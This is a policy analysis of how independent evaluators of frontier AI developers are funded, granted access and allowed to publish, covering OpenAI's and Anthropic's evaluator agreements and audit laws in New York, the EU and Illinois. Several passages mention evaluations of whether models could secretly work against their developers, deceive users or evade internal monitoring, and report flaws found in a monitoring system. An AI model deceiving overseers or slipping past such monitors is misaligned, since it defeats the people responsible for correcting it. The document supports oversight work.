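Developers could instead pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each large developer contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate the contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the entry requirements for evaluators, and move each evaluator to a different developer after a set period.

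Anthropic's expected $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or four to 20 times the proposed contribution. The two sums cover different things, but the comparison suggests that a company of this kind could afford a fund. The difficulty is getting rivals to give up control over who examines them.

With such a fund, no single developer could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But developers might all prefer lenient evaluators, and they could get them if they controlled the fund's board. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund, so its independence would depend on how quickly control passed to others. Having only one fund is also a risk. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

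### Government evaluators

A government can test models with its own staff or appoint a private evaluator. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute selected Scale AI to evaluate models using methods the two would develop together. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could decide whether to share their results with the institute, so a developer could withhold a bad result even though the government had chosen the evaluator.

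In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where accidents could badly harm outsiders, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators, under public oversight, would do most reviews of company practices and the tests that need only ordinary access.

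This is a sensible division, but the study describes how industries arrange their audits without measuring which arrangements work best. Stein and colleagues also estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of staff. Those people could earn far more elsewhere. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor in comparable fields, according to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026). A government evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

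Sacks opposes government testing before release, which he calls a "DMV for AI", after the US offices where drivers queue for their licences. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead, and that the largest companies would capture the regulator. His worry about delay is fair, since in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, partly so that officials could finish building their testing system. But Sacks expects delays of years, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a general release within a couple of weeks.

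His argument about China also points to a weakness he doesn't mention. A government that badly wants its own companies to win may not welcome a finding that slows them down. Ministers could still put pressure on the government's evaluators, even though the developer wouldn't be paying them.

### Insurers who bear the loss

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, the origin of the TÜV inspection organisations. An insurer that pays for explosions has good reason to want honest inspections. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the law would require developers to carry liability insurance and insurers would risk their own capital on their assessment of a model.

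Having an insurer choose and pay the evaluator would change the incentives more than most of the alternatives. An insurer that accepts a pass the system should not have received charges too little for coverage and may have to pay a large claim. But it has no financial incentive to prevent losses beyond the most it can be made to pay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident would cause $50 billion of damage, the insurance policy pays at most $1 billion, and a $5 million inspection would reduce the yearly chance of an accident from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The inspection would save the insurer an expected $1 million a year (0.001 × $1 billion), so the insurer would not find it worth buying, even though it would save society as a whole an expected $50 million a year. The insurer's interest is much closer to the public's for ordinary accidents, where the policy covers most of the damage.

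Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base prices on. Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks, unlike car crashes, may be systemic and global, and that insurance would need strong liability laws. If victims cannot hold the developer responsible, the insurer has no claims to pay and therefore no reason to inspect.

### Licensed verifiers whom developers hire

Fathom proposes that governments license "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers meet safety standards. The government would set the desired outcomes, and private verifiers would compete to develop good tests for them. Supporters argue that verifiers will understand the technology better than legislators do, and can update their methods faster than a government can rewrite its rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would use such verifiers, and several states have taken steps towards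 the idea.

In most versions of the plan, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. AI Frontiers considers this a serious design flaw. Freedman shares the concern but thinks government oversight is the way to address it. He told CNBC that without oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

A licence alone is unlikely to be enough, since New York's garages and Gujarat's auditors were also licensed. A licensing scheme for AI would need to inspect verifiers regularly, as is done with US accounting firms. The licensing body could also assign a verifier to each developer, which would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one while keeping most of the benefits of private expertise.

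### Adapting the Gujarat reform to AI

The measures in the Gujarat reform worked in combination, in a state with hundreds of factories, dozens of audit firms and legal limits on pollution. AI has a handful of frontier developers, few qualified evaluators and no agreed standard for passing an evaluation, so each measure would need some changes.

**Random assignment** would require developers to agree in advance to accept any evaluator on a list, or a law that made them do so. Otherwise a developer could refuse the evaluator it was assigned. The list would need separate sections for specialties such as biology, cybersecurity and company practices, and everyone on it would need security vetting beforehand. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a real conflict of interest, but someone else would have to rule on the objection.

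Random assignment protects an evaluator's independence less when there are few evaluators and developers. If five evaluators and five developers are matched at random every year, an evaluator has a 20 percent chance of being assigned the same developer the next year. Over five years, the chance of at least one immediate repeat is 59 percent (1 − 0.8⁴). The organisers can forbid immediate repeats, but every evaluator will still expect to be assigned each developer again before long. Random assignment would therefore weaken an evaluator's reason to please a particular client, but would not remove it.

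A central pool financed by AI developers would be less secure than the one that paid auditors in Gujarat, which did not depend on money from the factories they audited. If five companies contributed equally and one left after a bad report, the pool would lose a fifth of its income. Contributions should therefore be binding for several years and due before the evaluations begin, and the pool should hold a reserve. A compulsory levy would be even safer.

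A flat fee suits a pollution audit, which needs a known number of samples, but nobody knows in advance how much work an AI investigation will need. METR's return visits to OpenAI, for instance, were not originally planned. Under a flat fee, an evaluator who noticed something odd would lose money by looking into it. It would be better to fix the daily rate and pay for computing separately, with an extra budget that the evaluator can draw on without asking the developer.

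To back-check an evaluation, a second team needs the same version of the model, the same harness and settings, and the first team's complete outputs. The developer would have to keep that version available, which OpenAI did not do for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The second team can first mark the saved outputs again to see whether the first team reported them correctly. It can then rerun some of the tasks, allowing for the chance that a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

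Because there are so few evaluations, it makes more sense to recheck a fifth of the results in every report than to recheck one report in five. If an evaluator had misreported 20 of 200 results, a random check of 40 would have about a 1 percent chance of missing all 20. Reviews of company practices are harder to repeat, but a second team could reread a sample of the documents and interview some of the same people.

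The back-checkers also need to be independent of the evaluators. In a field this small, two organisations could easily end up checking each other's work and decide to be lenient. A government institute might be the best choice, since it doesn't compete for evaluation contracts.

**Paying for accuracy** would be the hardest part to transfer. Gujarat's formula compared an auditor's pollution reading with a second reading, but an AI evaluator may conclude that a risk is "low", and no instrument can confirm that. Scoring evaluators would require the developer to make specific claims, such as that its safeguards block a certain kind of request at least 99 times in 100. The organisers could also plant faults in a test model and count how many each evaluator found, subtracting points for false alarms.

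Even then, a ranking of five or six evaluators on one or two reports each would mostly reflect luck. Bonuses might also encourage evaluators to agree with whoever was likely to check them. It would be wiser to collect and publish the scores for a few years before basing bonuses on them.

If a commissioner can arrange only one part soon, back-checks are the best choice. They don't require rival companies to agree on a fund, and evidence from Gujarat and US accounting gives them some support of their own.

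### Questions about an evaluator's income and ties

A commissioner should put these questions to the evaluator in writing and publish the answers with the report. Some of the questions also apply to the evaluator's parent company, because a small evaluation unit can report its own income honestly but omit a far larger contract elsewhere in the firm.

- How much did the developer provide for this work, including free computing power, equipment and office space?
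- What share of the income of the team doing the work, as well as of the whole organisation, comes from this developer?
- What else does the organisation sell to the developer, buy from it or sell on its behalf, and what does it hope to sell in the next few years?
- Does any payment, bonus or future contract depend on the findings or on the model's release?
- If the report is unfavourable, how long is the evaluator's funding guaranteed, and who could end it sooner?
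- Who chose this evaluator, which others were considered, and how often has it assessed the same developer before?
- Who are the largest donors or shareholders, and do they have investments in this developer or its competitors?
- Do any of the people doing the work hold shares in an AI company? Those who used to work at one may own shares that they are not yet allowed to sell.
- Have any of them worked for the developer, applied for a job there or discussed one, and do they have a partner or close relative on its staff or board?
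- Which of these conflicts has the evaluator removed, for instance by taking someone off the project, and which has it only disclosed?
- Who outside the organisation will check a sample of the results, and who is paying them?

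## Setting an AI evaluator's access and right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to do its work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to assess some of OpenAI's safety tests without a fee. But according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on any request for more access, and may ask for redactions before the report is published.

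For an unpaid evaluator, V in the earlier inequality is the value of the next invitation, not of future fees. METR and Redwood Research admitted to this kind of pressure after investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to Reuters, they changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Other evaluators may make similar decisions without disclosing them.

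### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind September's open letter, had already tried to set common terms with AEF-1, a standard from December 2025. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their findings. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor, or a competitor that owns shares in the evaluator. SecureBio, an AEF-1 adopter that tests models for biological risks, does not let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings. But it withholds protected intellectual property and information that would be dangerous to publish, and it states whether the omissions materially affect its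 conclusions.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the disclosure questions are too narrow. The checklist's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic but didn't yet work there, so METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks itself, but a reader who looked only at that answer would have missed them.

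AEF-1's general rule on conflicts should lead a conscientious evaluator to mention a job offer even without a specific question about it. But a checklist is most useful for less conscientious evaluators, and adding that question would be easy. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't address the use of future access to influence an evaluation. That is harder to fix, because a developer can suggest that it might invite an evaluator back without owning, employing or paying anyone.

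The standard also comes from the people it governs. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. Evaluators know better than most people where developers interfere with their work, so they are well placed to write rules against it, but they have less reason to write strict rules about their own friends, donors and future jobs.

### Four levels of assurance

AEF-1 helps a reader find out how an evaluator worked. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence to place in the evaluator's conclusion.

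| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company supplies | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less of the company's word | Something about risk from the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
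| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions | How the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks looks, though deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect deception | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The difference between the top two levels is large. An AAL-4 auditor would have to know that the logs are complete, that the model under test is the one the company uses, and that nobody has hidden a second model. Olken's engineers could rule out most deception about a road by digging holes in it, but nobody yet has an equivalent test for a company with several data centres.

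Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit reports state which changes would invalidate their findings, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. For example, an evaluator who tested a model in December cannot vouch for a retrained version released to customers in February.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

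On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
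- Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

The table draws on Transluce's announcement, the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and two news reports: UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A term marked "unknown" may still be in the contract.

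| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Unknown | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unknown |
| Duration | Four months | Unknown | Six weeks from early December | Unknown |
| Access | Code, training data, and some public and unreleased models, for agreed claims and periods | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Models and internal systems, details unknown |
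| Who approves the evaluator's staff | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI | Unknown |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information, details unknown | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, details unknown |
| What the evaluator may not publish | What employees say, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Unknown | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Unknown |
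| May it say that restrictions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Route of appeal | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's executives and a board committee | Unknown |

Transluce has published the clearest terms. It will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also send its full findings, with nothing removed by OpenAI's managers, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain to the committee directly. But the committee's members oversee OpenAI, and the published terms don't require them to tell the public what they read.

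This matters most for internal-only models. Transluce will study at least one, and may publish nothing about it. If that model deceived its users while the released models did not, the committee would learn of it, but the public report could still be entirely favourable.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. However, Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

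Goodfire's work looks the least like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make their models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. Bak-Coleman adds that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, one of OpenAI's main rivals owns part of a company that evaluates OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would not rule out the assessment. None of this makes the work less useful to OpenAI's engineers, but outsiders would need to know more about the terms before counting it as an independent opinion on OpenAI.

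On the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the agreements seem to go beyond AAL-1 in the access they give to confidential material. They fall short of AAL-2 because each covers a narrow technical question and none covers how the company makes safety decisions.

None of the four appears to have published findings under these agreements by early December 2026. Transluce was only due to start then, so its six weeks will run into January 2027. Apollo plans two reports but had not announced a starting date. In an earlier pilot, between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards that the company says it has since fixed. The two evaluators agreed to publish only a summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo's and Transluce's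 terms improve on those limits.

### The pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. He was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for internal messages. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

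An evaluator who could read old messages or talk to whoever was on duty might have come across both of the warnings that OpenAI's staff did not act on before the Hugging Face breach. If the evaluator had been limited to lists of approved researchers and documents, they would have found the warnings only if somebody had thought to list the relevant people or documents.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that these assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a broader assessment, with more access, in early 2027.

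Some limits on an evaluator's access are reasonable. A company's internal messages contain customers' data, personnel matters and plans valuable to competitors. Even the Forum's open letter, which calls for the access of a "highly privileged" employee, makes an exception for customers' and other third parties' data. An evaluator may also soon be working at a competitor, which is less likely for an employee.

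Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims and supplement the company's expertise "where appropriate". An evaluator checking a particular claim needs only the evidence for that claim. The critics want evaluators who can find problems the company has not thought to ask about, and they can't say in advance which documents that will require.

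OpenAI has endorsed the second purpose too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its hope that evaluators will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". A list of approved interviewees is hard to reconcile with that hope. In the same announcement, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and President Trump. Mowshowitz takes the lack of any mention of Altman's promise as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from it. He also welcomes the agreements, because nobody forced OpenAI to make them and he thinks it chose good partners.

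Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly. OpenAI had not kept the promise by December 2026, though a broader assessment in 2027 might still fulfill it.

Anthropic's record is also incomplete. It gave METR data on unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers for a study of how fast Anthropic's AI is improving. But it describes that work as separate from the embedded evaluators it promised in September. When it announced the contract with Accenture, it had not settled what Faculty's evaluators could see or publish.

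### Who has the final say over the report

Editorial control is separate from access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In October 2026, Reuters reported that both companies had privately been asking for much more control than this. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's position with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

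Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluation firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

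The companies' main worry is that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. The talks covered having company employees watch the evaluators, and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Because so few people are qualified, the second measure would make evaluators harder to find. It would also make an evaluator more dependent on a single developer, unless someone guaranteed its income during that time.

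A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to redact it, because it lets a developer block a report that contains no secrets. Anthropic may need a trial period with a new firm, but readers should treat any report published under an approval condition as one the developer has agreed to. That condition could apply to Faculty.

A right to redact can come close to a right of approval if the contract defines confidential information broadly. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Transluce is protected mostly by its right to say that redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo has that right too, and OpenAI has also agreed not to redact an Apollo finding just because it is unfavourable. That commitment is hard to enforce because the same paragraph can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive.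 A person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that developers' secrets can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Korbak. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

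OpenAI says the three researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. They were accused of passing some of it to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. In a statement on 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said their investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that it had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

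The three researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outsiders. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

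OpenAI has not published its investigation, and the first news reports did not identify the information or the organisation that allegedly received it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which version is right. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its relationship with METR, but six weeks later METR was among the four evaluators OpenAI announced.

Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who knows about a problem now has a reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator. Clear rules about what staff may discuss would help. Apollo's rule on employees who aren't on the list protects them from revealing a secret by accident, but the company also learns from it who tried to talk.

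### Terms to settle before the work begins

Once an evaluator is inside the building and has seen something awkward, it is a bad time to negotiate. A commissioner should get the following in writing first:

- A list of the records, models and systems the evaluator can use by right, and a named person outside the project team who rules on further requests within a few days.
- The only grounds on which the developer may reject a member of the evaluator's staff, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest.
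- Permission to speak privately with any employee who agrees to it, and a promise not to punish that employee for answering truthfully.
- A closed list of reasons for redaction, and a date after which the evaluator may publish if the developer has not replied. Without a date, the developer could hold the report until after the model's release.
- The right to publish a log of every refused request, and to say which conclusions the redactions affect.
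- A full copy for someone with the power to act on it, such as a board committee or a regulator.

The contract should also guarantee the evaluator access for the next assessment before it delivers its first report. This would weaken the pressure that Bak-Coleman describes. Transluce has no such guarantee, because it and OpenAI had not finalised the details of the 2027 assessment when they announced the pilot. It may have to write its first report while negotiating the next assessment.

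### A favourable report with missing evidence

Suppose an evaluator reports that it found no serious misbehaviour in a developer's internal use of a model. It had asked for records from ten teams, but the developer withheld four teams' records to protect trade secrets. How reassured should a reader of the report be?

All the figures here are invented. Before opening the report, the reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a serious problem, which would show up in the records of just one team. An evaluator who sees those records will notice the problem nine times out of ten, and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a problem exists despite the favourable report is

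P(problem | report) = 0.2·a / (0.2·a + 0.8·b)

Here, a is the chance of getting this report if there is a problem, and b is the chance if there is none.

With all ten sets of records, a is 0.1 and b is 1, so the chance of a problem drops from 20 percent to 0.02/0.82, or about 2 percent. If the developer withholds four sets for reasons unrelated to the problem, the evaluator has a 60 percent chance of seeing the relevant records. Then a is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46, and the chance of a problem drops only to about 10 percent.

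| What happened | a | b | Chance of a problem after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator saw everything and published the evidence | 0.10 | 1 | 2% |
| Evaluator saw everything, but the developer redacted the evidence | 0.40 | 1 | 9% |
| Developer withheld four teams' records for unrelated reasons | 0.46 | 1 | 10% |
| Developer would withhold four teams' records in any case, and made sure to include any team with a problem | 1 | 1 | 20% |
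| Same, but a developer with nothing to hide would have withheld records only half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |

In the fourth case, the report is worthless. In the fifth, a favourable report should leave the reader more worried than before, because the refusal is a bad sign. A reader seldom knows which case applies, but the developer's explanation helps. A refusal is less suspicious if the developer set the limit before the work began, applies it to every evaluator, and lets someone independent confirm the reason.

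Redaction differs from refusal because the evaluator has seen the evidence. The second row assumes the reader can't check the reasoning and so expects the evaluator to catch a problem only 60 percent of the time, down from 90. A reader who trusts the evaluator completely would stay at 2 percent.

The reader should also narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. "No serious misbehaviour in the six teams we examined" may be well supported even when the broader claim is not. A report that mentions no redactions is reassuring only if the evaluator was free to mention them. METR and Redwood did not have that freedom in the summer pilot.

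METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was heavily redacted. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed much of the acceleration came from AI itself. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says the redactions limited what METR could say about more detailed estimates, and that METR's team disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

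METR says it was free to publish its overall conclusions on risk, but that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its statement is reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

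It isn't clear whether the report's finding of rapid progress was favourable to Anthropic. Such progress alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but investors may have liked the finding, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR. Readers could then check METR's judgment without rivals learning the details.

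## Legal requirements for independent AI audits

The agreements between developers and evaluators are private contracts, so a developer can let one lapse or offer the next evaluator worse terms. A law can set terms that neither side can waive. By December 2026, several governments had passed laws on independent audits of AI systems or online platforms, but most of these laws let the audited party choose and pay its auditor.

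### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must tell candidates about the tool, and each year they must hire an independent auditor and post a summary of the results on their websites.

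The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law doesn't require the auditor to check for other kinds of discrimination, so a tool that rejected every disabled applicant could still get a perfect result.

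Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or the software vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, or relies on an audit that the vendor commissioned. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no change after a poor result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

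Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises companies on AI rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors needs no audit, and an outsider can't easily check whether recruiters use it that way.

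Few audits are public. Gerchick (2025) looked for every audit public as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit, though some of the other companies may not have used a covered tool in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools and that the city had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024.

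### The State Comptroller's recheck

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. DLA Piper reports both counts, and Timko and Schmidt also report the 17 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

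One company may account for several of the 17 potential violations, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have had a problem. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The city has declined to investigate all of them fully, so nobody has established how many were real. Even so, the city counted only one in the same documents, which suggests that its review was superficial. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it was probably missing faults rather than hiding them.

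The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, so they were not a random sample. Neither count covers employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls failed to reach the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

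Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it lacked the resources to do more. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

### Annual audits of large online platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the Act restricts their relationship in three ways:

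- The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it.
- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

Over ten years, an auditor can hope for nine renewals after its first year, so it still has a lot of future business to lose by reporting a fault.

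The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to say what it will do or explain why it won't. The platform may remove confidential information from the version it publishes, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

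Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms wrote most of them, and several platforms received negative opinions, so auditors paid by the platform do report faults. But some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the reports left some of the most disputed questions unanswered. Readers also can't tell from the reports how many faults the auditors missed. Comparing the auditors' opinions with the Commission's later findings on the same duties would be a useful check.

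### The EU code of practice for AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one.

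The developer appoints the evaluator, and the code provides no source of payment other than the developer. The code describes evaluators' qualifications, such as technical skill and information security, in more detail than their independence. The developer sends the evaluator's report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary of the developer's own risk report.

The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has no say in who does the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

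### Illinois's annual audits from 2028

Illinois became the third US state to regulate large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required developers to publish safety information, but Illinois also requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move away from trusting what developers report about themselves.

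From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, together with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The company hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results.

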